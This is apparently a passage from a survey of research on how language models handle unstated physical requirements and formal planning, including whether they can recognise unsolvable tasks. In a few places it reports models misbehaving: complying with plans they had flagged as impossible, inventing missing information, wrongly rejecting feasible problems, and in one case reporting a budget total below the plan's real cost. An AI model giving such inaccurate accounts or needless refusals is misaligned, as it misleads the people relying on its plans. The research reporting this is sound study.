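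| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | First distance favouring driving, coffee shop | First distance favouring driving, car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m (the shortest tested) |

The requirement had some influence, but at short range the distance outweighed it. The car wash and coffee shop scores fell in much the same way as the distance grew, and the car wash score was lower by 2.0 to 10.1 on average, depending on the model. If the requirement had settled the answer, the car wash score would have been negative at every distance, but Qwen3-32B still favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away.

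GPT-OSS-120B's correct answer is unimpressive because the model had only a weak preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, and a small push was enough to make it favour driving. However, these scores measure the probability of an immediate answer, and a model that reasons first might answer differently.

### When the cautious answer is wrong

A model that always recommends driving would pass the car wash test even if it didn't recognize that the car has to be there, but it would give the wrong answer if the user only wanted to buy a gift card at the car wash. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday choices with two versions of each. A small edit between versions removes the unstated requirement and reverses the right answer. In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry.

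Ten models answered each version seven times. The table shows how often some of the models chose the action that met the requirement, such as driving.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
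| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

A model that misses a requirement falsely accepts the easier plan, and a model that applies a requirement that no longer holds falsely rejects it. All ten models made the second error more often. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the requirement applied, but ranked fourth on the difference between the two columns. The human figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

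The July 2026 versions of the models still had the car wash problem. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 47% of the time. When a user asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models correctly said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

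### Writing down the goal first

Giving a model more facts may not be the best remedy. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. With no added instructions, it never gave the right answer, which is to drive. When the prompt included facts about the user, such as their car model and that the car was in the driveway, it was right 6 times (30%).

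The model was right in 17 of 20 replies (85%) when the prompt gave it no extra facts but told it to set out the situation, task, action and result. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones. The format added no physical knowledge, so the model must already have known what it needed to.

This remedy worked much less well inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 20 trials with the same short prompt, and then in 100 out of 100. When Jo put the format inside a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, the model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 (30%) with another.

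Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model recommended walking and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there. This fits Jo's explanation, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, including its length and an instruction to play a job candidate, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

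Neither experiment included a case where walking was right, so a prompt that made the model favour driving would also have scored well. Li and colleagues checked for this on CORE-100 by asking four models to think step by step, list the conditions for reaching the goal, or break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model clearly improved the difference between the two versions, and only by 0.04. Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse, because the model applied more requirements that were not there. But these averages cover all 100 pairs, so they could hide a gain on questions like the car wash.

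### Mentioning the problem and carrying on

A model may also recognize the problem and still go along with the plan. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,145 requests that depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes numbers that could lead the model to calculate a cost or a schedule. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and must not provide a plan that ignores it.

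Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest pass rate of the 12 models, at 54.8% of requests, followed by GPT-5.5 at 45.5%. GPT-5.5 recognized the problem but complied anyway on another 21.7%. GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, did this on 44.0% of requests and had a pass rate of only 27.1%. Models did worse when a request contained more numbers.

While building the test, the researchers kept requests that a strong model failed and rewrote those it handled well, so these results don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. As with RoboAbstention, a model that objected to every request would get a perfect score.

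In a follow-up experiment, Wu and colleagues returned to the cases in which four of the models had recognized the problem but complied anyway, and asked them about the underlying physical fact without the original task. Every model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly, which is good evidence that the models had the knowledge in those cases. It is much weaker evidence about requests where they never mentioned the problem, because the researchers did not repeat the experiment on those.

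These studies test no models newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so it remains unclear how the latest models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, handle unstated requirements.

### A kitchen where errors stay hidden

The car wash plan fails as soon as the person arrives without a car, but other plans run to the end and still go wrong. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) defines a latent failure as an error that stops no step but later spoils or endangers the result. To detect such errors, the paper introduces a simulated kitchen with 77 actions, 262 objects and about 46,800 plausible ways to combine them.

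Each action has preconditions and effects, and each object has properties and a current state. For example, an egg starts out raw, whole and dirty in the fridge. A program runs the model's plan one step at a time and updates these states. It records an immediate failure if a step's preconditions do not hold, such as chopping without first picking up a knife. After the last step, it checks for latent failures, including contaminated food and appliances left on.

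Suppose a robot prepares chicken and a salad with the same cutting board:

| Step | Do the preconditions hold? | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Slice raw chicken on the board | Yes | The board is contaminated |
| Cook the chicken | Yes | The chicken is safe, but the board is still contaminated |
| Slice vegetables on the board | Yes | The vegetables are contaminated |
| Put the vegetables in a salad | Yes | The salad is contaminated |
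| Serve the meal | Yes | Someone may eat contaminated food |

An ordinary executability check would pass this plan. Washing the board after the first step would have prevented the problem, but after the third it would be too late, so Lu and colleagues class the error as irreversible. A cook who noticed could still throw the vegetables away and start again, but the robot gets no sign that anything is wrong.

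The researchers asked six models to plan 100 cooking tasks, which averaged about 27 actions each. Gemini 3 Flash did best but produced only 17 error-free plans, and Llama 3.3 70B produced none.

That headline result makes the models look worse at noticing unstated requirements than they are. In many of the immediate failures, the model broke the prompt's explicit rule that the robot can hold only one object at a time. For example, a model tried to pick up an egg while holding a bowl, which a human cook could do with two hands. The latent failures, which are more relevant here, affected 29% to 56% of plans, depending on the model. They most often involved contamination spreading by contact, but models also skipped washing and left ovens on.

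Giving a model updates after each step of its plan did not reduce latent failures. GPT-5.4 made 1.75 immediate and 1.11 latent failures per plan when it wrote the whole plan in advance. With ReAct, a method that provides these updates, immediate failures fell to 0.06 but latent ones rose to 1.98. The simulator returned an error when a step was impossible, but gave no warning when a board became contaminated.

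### Checking a plan before anyone cooks

Lu and colleagues tried two ways to catch errors in advance. In the first, self-review, the model wrote a plan and then corrected it using a checklist. In the second, which they call counterfactual foresight, it had to simulate each step before adding it to the plan. The prompt told it to check:

- where the robot was, what it was holding, and which containers and appliances were open or on
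- whether the next action's preconditions held
- what the action would change, and whether that would get in the way of later steps
- whether it would create a hazard, such as moving raw meat and then vegetables onto the same board
- whether everything would be safe at the end.

If a check failed, the model had to revise the step. GPT-5.4's original plan for one dish involved handling raw bacon and then touching the bread with unwashed hands. With the foresight prompt, the plan had the bread handled before the bacon and added a step to turn off the stove.

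The table shows how many of the 100 plans contained errors.

| Model | Any failure: original | Self-review | Foresight | Latent failure: original | Self-review | Foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 65 | 46 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 56 | 48 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 73 | 76 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 98 | 74 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 99 | 46 | 39 | 37 |
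| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 52 | 46 | 43 |

Self-review cut GPT-5.4's plans with latent failures from 56 to 14, but Llama 3.3's only from 52 to 46. A model apparently needs to be fairly capable to find its own mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced fewer faulty plans overall with foresight than with self-review, mainly because foresight prevented more immediate failures, but both had slightly fewer latent failures with self-review.

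Some of the improvement that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 showed with the foresight prompt may come from extra reasoning. GPT-5.4 used low reasoning effort for its original plans and high effort with the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 used extended thinking only with the prompt. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same settings both times and still improved, from 99 faulty plans to 74, so the prompt does seem to help.

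Both prompts also named many of the hazards the program checked for, including raw meat, unwashed produce and appliances left on. When the researchers tested the parts of the foresight prompt separately on GPT-5.4, tracking the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent failures almost unchanged, at 1.13. The hazard checks alone halved latent failures, to 0.55. GPT-5.4's training presumably covered the fact that raw meat can contaminate a cutting board, and the checks helped mainly by prompting it to look for this. The prompt would probably help less with hazards its writer had not thought of.

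### Using objects for something else

A reminder helps less when the model does not know whether something will work. *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an early test of improvised tool use, contains 1,683 problems written by GPT-4, such as reheating pizza in a hotel room with an iron, some foil and a few other objects. People judged 1,306 of them solvable and 377 unsolvable.

On a sample of 323 problems, a person working alone answered correctly 65.1% of the time and GPT-4 did so 62.4% of the time. Only 2.1% of GPT-4's answers correctly explained why a problem was unsolvable, compared with 9.9% of people's. However, people sometimes gave up on solvable problems because they lacked specialist knowledge. One participant did not know how to get rid of aphids, while GPT-4 suggested a garlic spray.

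When Tian and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions, the most common error (42.4%) was using a tool in a way that would not work, such as stapling tape onto broken glasses. Another 10.8% were spatial errors, such as putting a shoe box inside a DVD case, and 9.5% violated a limit stated in the problem. Asking GPT-4 to check each step reduced its infeasible solutions by 9.7 percentage points. The same request did not help Claude 2 or Llama 2, and Llama 2 always labeled its first answer wrong.

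These models are long out of date, but Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted 307 of the household problems to test newer models in *AdaPlanBench*. They removed the original lists of tools and gave each task a hidden set of restrictions. A model learns of a restriction only when its plan breaks it. For example, a model that suggests ironing a creased suit may learn that there is no iron at home, or that the user is worried about tools that get very hot, and then has to find another way. In the main test, each task had about 20 hidden limits on tools and 22 user preferences.

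To succeed, a final plan had to respect every restriction and get good marks from three AI judges for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. GPT-5 succeeded on 67.75% of tasks, the best result of the ten models. On 91.2% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a plan that respected every restriction, but it succeeded on only 34.5%. Most of its plans respected the restrictions but did not get good enough marks from the judges.

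Liu and colleagues then tested whether the models were failing because they forgot restrictions, by listing every known one at each turn. The models broke fewer restrictions, but for three of the four tested, the success rate rose by less than three percentage points. A model that remembers there is no iron must still find another way to remove the creases. The judges were also language models, so some low marks could reflect their mistakes about what works, although human annotators largely agreed with the judges.

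### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

The car wash failures seem to come mostly from models not using what they know. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 85% correct without learning any new facts. With no added instructions, it corrected 95% of its wrong answers after Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. That question strongly hints at the answer, but a model has to know that a car wash needs a car to understand the hint.

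Missing knowledge better explains some failures with improvised tools, where success depends on details such as whether an edge is sharp enough. Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) tested this with 333 illustrated scenes in *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*. A model had to find an object, and the part of it, that could do an unusual job, such as a key's serrated edge for cutting tape. It could request close-up pictures before answering.

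Among models not trained for this task, Qwen3-VL-32B did best, choosing both the right object and the right part in 24.0% of scenes. GPT-5.4 chose the right object in 43.5% of scenes, but both the right object and the right part in only 19.2%. Training on other scenes, with examples that linked the properties of parts to their uses, raised the score of the small Qwen3-VL-4B from 15.6% to 41.7%. The training and test scenes had no objects in common, so the model had learned something that applied to new objects.

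The improvement may not have come from learning physics, however, because the training also taught the model which parts to inspect and which tempting answers to reject. Imitating good examples raised its score only to 20.4%. Most of the gain came after Qian and colleagues added training that contrasted good reasoning with plausible but wrong reasoning. The untrained models often hadn't looked closely enough. When Qwen3-VL-32B failed to choose the right part, it had inspected that part only 11% of the time.

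When a model's plan overlooks a physical requirement, a reviewer can often tell whether the model lacks the relevant fact or failed to apply it by asking about that fact separately. If the model answers that a slotted spoon can't hold water but still plans to carry water in one, a check at the right moment may fix the plan. If it answers that the spoon will work, asking it to review the plan again is unlikely to help, and someone will have to supply the fact or try the spoon.

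## Can models check a formal plan, or recognise that no plan exists?

A formal planning problem lists every object, action and precondition, so a program can determine with certainty whether a plan works. Researchers can therefore test how well a model reasons about a plan without also testing its knowledge of everyday things such as car washes and cutting boards.

### Three blocks and one hand

Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. The domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. The task file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

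The best-known test domain is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table, one at a time. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it. The hand has four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up *x* | *x* is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds *x* | *x* is clear and on the table, hand is empty |
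| Put down *x* | Hand holds *x* | *x* is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds *x* |
| Stack *x* on *y* | Hand holds *x*, *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds *x*, *y* is clear |
| Unstack *x* from *y* | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds *x*, *y* is clear | *x* is on *y*, *x* is clear, hand is empty |

Suppose that block C is on top of block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The main part of the task file would look like this:

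```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear b) (clear c) (hand-empty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

A state is simply the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, write the result of performing action *a* in state *s* as

(*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which means removing the facts that stop being true and then adding the ones that become true. Anyone can check a plan by hand in this way:

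| Step | Do the preconditions hold? | State after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack C from A | Yes: C is on A and clear, hand is empty | Hand holds C; A and B are on the table |
| 2. Put down C | Yes: hand holds C | All three blocks are on the table and clear |
| 3. Pick up B | Yes: B is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds B; A and C are on the table |
| 4. Stack B on C | Yes: hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C; A is on the table |
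| 5. Pick up A | Yes: A is clear and on the table, hand is empty | Hand holds A; B is on C |
| 6. Stack A on B | Yes: hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, B is on C: goal reached |

An easy mistake is to build the top of the tower first, for example by following step 2 with picking up A, stacking it on B and then picking up B. The last action cannot be carried out because B is no longer clear. A validator such as VAL would report that action and the unmet condition. If the plan stopped after stacking A on B, it would be executable but not valid, because B would still be on the table instead of on C.

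### Why it is harder to show that no plan exists

Checking a written plan takes little computation. The work grows roughly with the number of steps multiplied by the number of facts. A valid plan is therefore an easily checked proof that a task is solvable.

An unsolvable task often has no such convenient proof. Without one, the checker has to rule out every possible sequence of actions, which may mean going through every state the actions can reach. Three blocks have only 22 states, including those in which the hand holds a block. Ten blocks have about 59 million, counting only those in which the hand is empty.

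Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and no known method solves them all in polynomial time. Even a solvable task can need an extremely long plan. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs, for example, takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

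That result is about the worst case, though, and some unsolvable tasks have very short proofs. If the goal for the three blocks also required C to be on A, each block would have to be above itself. That is impossible, so we could prove the task unsolvable without listing the 22 states.

Planning programs also have a quick partial test called delete relaxation, which assumes that once a fact becomes true, it stays true. This makes every task easier, so if the goal still cannot be reached, the real task is unsolvable. Suppose a robot has two grippers, and at the start neither is free or holding a ball. It needs a free gripper to pick up a ball, but it can free a gripper only by dropping a ball, so it can never move a ball. Delete relaxation detects this immediately. It does not detect the circular tower, because "A on B", "B on C" and "C on A" can each become true at some point, and the test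 then keeps them all true together.

Whether a program can recognise that no plan exists sometimes depends on finding the right argument. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) compares programs on unsolvable tasks in which actions take time. In one group of tasks, a planner identified 101 as unsolvable just by working out that no robot had enough battery charge to move. Another group was hard for every program because a short proof required noticing that many repair actions were interchangeable, which none of the programs checked for.

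### Early models passed most bad plans

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, so researchers hoped that a language model could improve its plans by criticizing them. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested this on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 wrote a plan, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it and explained any errors. This repeated until the checker approved a plan or 15 rounds had passed.

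Having GPT-4 check its own plans raised the share of problems it solved from 40% to 55%. When the plan validator VAL checked them instead, GPT-4 solved 88%. As a checker, GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid, a false acceptance rate of 84%, and rejected only one of the 55 valid ones.

The 84% probably overstates how often GPT-4 would approve a randomly chosen bad plan. Whenever the checker rejected a plan, GPT-4 wrote another, so most of the bad plans left at the end were ones the checker had wrongly approved. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a much lower false acceptance rate of 19% (64 of 345 bad Blocksworld plans). But in the same paper, the checker rejected 100 of 103 good plans for "Mystery Blocksworld", which has the same rules but disguises the names of the actions and facts.

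Valmeekam and colleagues also varied how much feedback GPT-4 received from VAL about a bad plan. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems when the feedback was only that the plan was wrong, and 43 of 50 when it also identified the first error. Listing every error gave no further improvement. Most of the benefit therefore came from a reliable verdict and the chance to try again.

These results supported LLM-Modulo, a proposal from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues in which a language model suggests plans and an external checker tests them. The checker is sound, meaning that it never approves an invalid plan. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) report that this method had reached 82% on a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% on Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane.

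LLM-Modulo guarantees that any plan it returns is valid according to the written rules. If it returns no plan, that doesn't prove the task is unsolvable, because the model may just not have suggested a valid plan yet.

### Checking every step

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a reply to the early results. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro check its own plans with almost the same procedure as the table of six steps above. For each action, the prompt told the model to:

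- look up the preconditions
- check whether they held
- apply the action and write out the new state.

If the model found an error, it wrote a new plan with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt, for up to ten rounds. In some tests, the model judged each plan five times and the majority verdict was used. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| | First plan | Self-critique | Self-critique with voting | External validator |
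|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 22.3 | 35.2 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2 | 79.5 | 84.6 (separate set) | 92.7 |
| Logistics | 60.7 | 93.2 | not tested | 95.0 |
| Harder Logistics | 18.9 | 32.8 | not tested | 38.8 |

On the smaller Blocksworld problems, self-critique with voting was almost as good as a perfect checker. On problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique without voting scored 13 percentage points below the external validator. Voting added about five points on a separate set of 1,000 such problems, where it reached 84.6%. Most of the remaining errors came from accepting invalid plans, and the model very rarely rejected valid ones. On disguised Blocksworld, the score reached only 37.3% even with the external validator, so the main obstacle there was writing a valid plan rather than recognizing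 one.

Most of the improvement depended on the instructions in the prompt. On those 1,000 problems, Gemini's first plans were right about 56% of the time, and the full checking prompt without voting raised this to 79.5%. Leaving the domain's rules out of the prompt lowered the final score to 74.4%, and also removing the three-step procedure lowered it to 64.0%. With a prompt that asked the model to evaluate the plan carefully but did not tell it to check each action, the score was only 57.5%. The weak results from 2023 may therefore be due in large part to how those researchers asked for the check, although the newer study also used a different model and gave it 16 example plans.

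The same prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. But it did not improve the score of Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, on Blocksworld.

A model that reviews one action at a time may not get the same benefit. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested agents built on models including GPT-4o. They added a critic, a separate call to the same model that approved or rejected each action before it was taken. A violated precondition ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. The critic had only the information the agent already had, and could not look up the current state. It also rejected so many proposals that 15% of the attempts used up their allowed calls, compared with 0.6% without it.

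More recent models can check small plans very accurately. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) tested models on a simplified plan-checking task from PlanBench, a widely used set of planning tests that Valmeekam's group began in 2022. The models only had to decide whether each plan was valid. In one method, the model judged the plan directly. In the other, it translated the plan and its goal into a formal description, and a conventional program called a model checker gave the verdict.

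The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of approved plans that are valid) and recall (the share of valid plans that the judge approves):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With translation, GPT-5 had an F1 of 96.3%, with precision of 99.4% and recall of 93.3%. These figures exclude the 6.9% of cases where the translation produced no usable verdict. Its F1 was higher, at 99.65%, when it judged the plans directly. It then accepted about 0.5% of the invalid plans, a rate calculated from the published figures. GPT-4o accepted about 3% of the invalid plans but rejected 32% of the valid ones.

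Formal checking still has an advantage, because a person can inspect the translation and rerun the check. However, the model checker's guarantee covers only the translation, and Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully matching what the original plan was meant to do.

### What can happen next, and what can never happen

A model that can follow a written plan may still be unable to say what else is possible. Kokel and colleagues tested this with 1,040 questions, split equally among eight types of task and drawn from 13 planning domains. The models had to write their own answers rather than choose from a list.

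In one task, applicability, the model must list every action that is possible in the current state. At the start of the three-block example, these are unstacking C from A and picking up B. A model gets no credit if it misses one or adds one. In the reachability task, the model must name a fact that can never become true, such as "A is on A", or, for action reachability, an action that can never become possible. If every fact or action is reachable, the right answer is "None".

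Reachability questions are small tests of whether a model can recognise that no plan exists, because a fact is unreachable exactly when no plan can make it true. Kokel and colleagues ran a planner to check answers they had not already classified.

| Task | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the effects of an action | 89% | o1-preview |
| Find the first impossible step in a plan | 78% | o1-mini |
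| Name a fact that can never become true | 68% | GPT OSS 120B |
| List every action that is possible now | 44% | o1-preview |
| Name an action that can never become possible | 13% | GPT OSS 120B |

These scores probably understate the reasoning models' ability, because the researchers limited most answers to 1,000 tokens (pieces of text), or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models. Some questions also tested skills other than planning. When asked to find the first impossible step, o1-preview scored 26%, but 86% of its wrong answers were off by one position, so it may have found the right area of the plan and miscounted.

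The 13% is harder to discount, since many of the correct answers were easy. Of o1-preview's 16 correct answers on action reachability, nine were "None" and another four relied on the fact that a block can't be placed on or removed from itself.

Newer open models show a similar divide. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on the same questions. They then asked whether a single planning ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. A statistical model with two abilities fitted better, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

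*p* = σ(*θ*₁ − *b*₁) × σ(*θ*₂ − *b*₂),

where *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ are the model's two abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ converts a number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other.

One ability mainly covers plan checking, applicability and the effects of actions, and it improved with larger models and more reasoning. The other hardly improved, and it covers reachability and landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every valid plan. Of the eight models that could properly use files to record visited states and dead ends, seven did not become more accurate overall when given them.

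The largest models in this study had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the best current systems. They suggest that a model can be good at checking plans without being good at recognizing goals that no plan can achieve.

### Impossible block towers

When OpenAI launched o1, an early reasoning model, it claimed the model could now recognize unsolvable problems. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the preview version in 2024. They took 100 of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks, and made each goal impossible by adding another "*x* is on *y*" condition. They also gave the model the full PDDL so that a loose reading of "on" could not make an impossible goal seem achievable.

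| o1-preview's response | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable task: recognized as unsolvable | 27% | 16% |
| Unsolvable task: empty plan, no explanation | 19% | 5% |
| Unsolvable task: full plan | 54% | 79% |
| Solvable task: wrongly called unsolvable | 0% | 11.5% |

On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview failed to recognise most of the unsolvable tasks but never called a solvable one impossible. On a disguised version that used random strings for names, it called 16% of the unsolvable tasks impossible, but also 11.5% of the solvable ones, so its verdict was weak evidence of whether a plan existed.

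The same model solved 97.8% of the ordinary solvable problems. Computational complexity can't explain the gap, because a contradiction between a few "on" conditions is quick to prove. The model may not have looked for a contradiction when the prompt asked for a plan.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made tasks unsolvable in more varied ways. They removed the only truck in the city where a package had to go, reduced a server's capacity below the load it had to carry, or left a robot with no usable gripper. Models recognized that the task was unsolvable in only 32 of 360 attempts, and these successes had little variety. Of the 22 correct verdicts from models that planned in advance, 13 were about a single gripper task. When agents acted step by step and missed that a task was unsolvable, about nine in ten attempts ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold.

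All four models in that study dated from 2024 and early 2025 and had no built-in reasoning.

### What reasoning changes

BanglaPlan, the set of 1,000 everyday planning problems by Masud and colleagues, tests much newer models. The problems are in ordinary Bangla, not PDDL, but they state every rule and have exact answers. To make a problem infeasible, the writers changed one number or rule so that no plan could work, often by a tiny margin. A task might require 187 units, for example, when only 186 are available.

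The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B with its reasoning mode off and on, which isolates the effect of reasoning within one model:

| | Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning on | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible problems recognized | 64.1% | 90.2% | 99.6% |
| Feasible problems wrongly rejected | 41.0% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Feasible problems with a correct plan | 19.5% | 76.9% | 98.4% |
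| All problems answered correctly | 30.9% | 80.3% | 98.7% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered "infeasible" to almost half of the problems and scored only a little higher than the 25.6% it would have got by always giving that answer. With reasoning on, it caught more of the infeasible problems and rejected far fewer feasible ones, whereas greater caution alone would have made it reject more feasible ones.

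Without reasoning, the model also seemed to confuse difficulty with impossibility. Its rate of correct plans fell from 37.2% on the easy problems to 7.4% on the hard ones, while its recognition of infeasible problems rose from 54.0% to 67.0%. The model probably answered "infeasible" more often as the problems got harder, rather than becoming better at judging feasibility.

Translating the prompts into English had a similar effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. It recognized 62.5% of the infeasible problems, up from 30.9%, but its false rejections rose from 16.5% to 48.3%, and it wrote hardly any more correct plans.

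GPT-6.1 Sol missed only one of the 256 infeasible problems, even at a low reasoning setting. Its plan for that problem cost one taka more than the budget of 61,799 taka, and the model reported a total below the real cost. Every prompt told the models how to answer if a problem was infeasible, so BanglaPlan does not show whether they would have said a problem was infeasible without that instruction.

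Reasoning also helps when a model can search every possibility. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models pictures of mazes and asked them to find the shortest path to a treasure or report that no path existed. A maze is a small planning problem whose states are the squares. A model can prove that no path exists by marking every square reachable from the start and finding that the treasure is not among them.

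One group contained 14 mazes with no path. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 got one right and GPT-5.5 got two. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.4 got 13 right and GPT-5.5 got all 14. GPT-5.5 was also right about whether a path existed in 99 of the 100 main mazes, so it was not just rejecting every maze. The models typically converted the picture into a grid of text and worked through the paths one move at a time. That method uses a lot of text, and GPT-5.5 solved only four of ten larger mazes, partly because it reached its token limit.

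The BanglaPlan and maze results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that reasoning hardly helped with reachability, because the problems differ. Recognising that a BanglaPlan problem is infeasible often requires only careful arithmetic, and a small maze has few enough squares to search completely. A PDDL domain may have neither a simple contradiction nor a small number of states, in which case the model has to find an argument that covers states it has not visited, such as the argument about the battery charge. The evidence that models can do this reliably is much weaker.

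*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models recognized unsolvable tasks far more often when the instructions contained an explicit contradiction than when necessary information was missing. They often invented the missing information.

### Writing plans at competition level

Models have become much better at writing plans. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models and conventional planners on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models worked without tools, and the plan validator VAL checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

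| | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The overall lead did not hold in every domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about tightening nuts with spanners, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. On tasks about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Disguising the names made little difference to Gemini's total. Gemini often recognized the familiar puzzle anyway in four of the eight domains, but it also lost few tasks in the other four.

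These results do not measure whether Gemini can recognize an impossible task. The score counts valid plans, so a correct verdict of "unsolvable" could never earn a point. A model would lose nothing by always attempting a plan, and VAL discarded the invalid ones. The score also does not distinguish giving up on a hard task from confidently submitting an invalid plan, though the difference would matter to anyone about to carry out the plan.

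In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) observed this tendency to always attempt a plan. They gradually renamed the facts in Blocksworld problems without changing the underlying rules. The language model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, but the model never declined to answer. The additional failures were malformed plans and plans with actions whose preconditions did not hold.

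An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. Debnath and colleagues measured the difficulty of their problems with an exhaustive search that stopped at 12 steps or 5,000 states. They left out every problem the search did not solve, because reaching either limit does not show whether a plan exists. The same caution applies when a language model reports failure after a long attempt.

### When the written world is wrong

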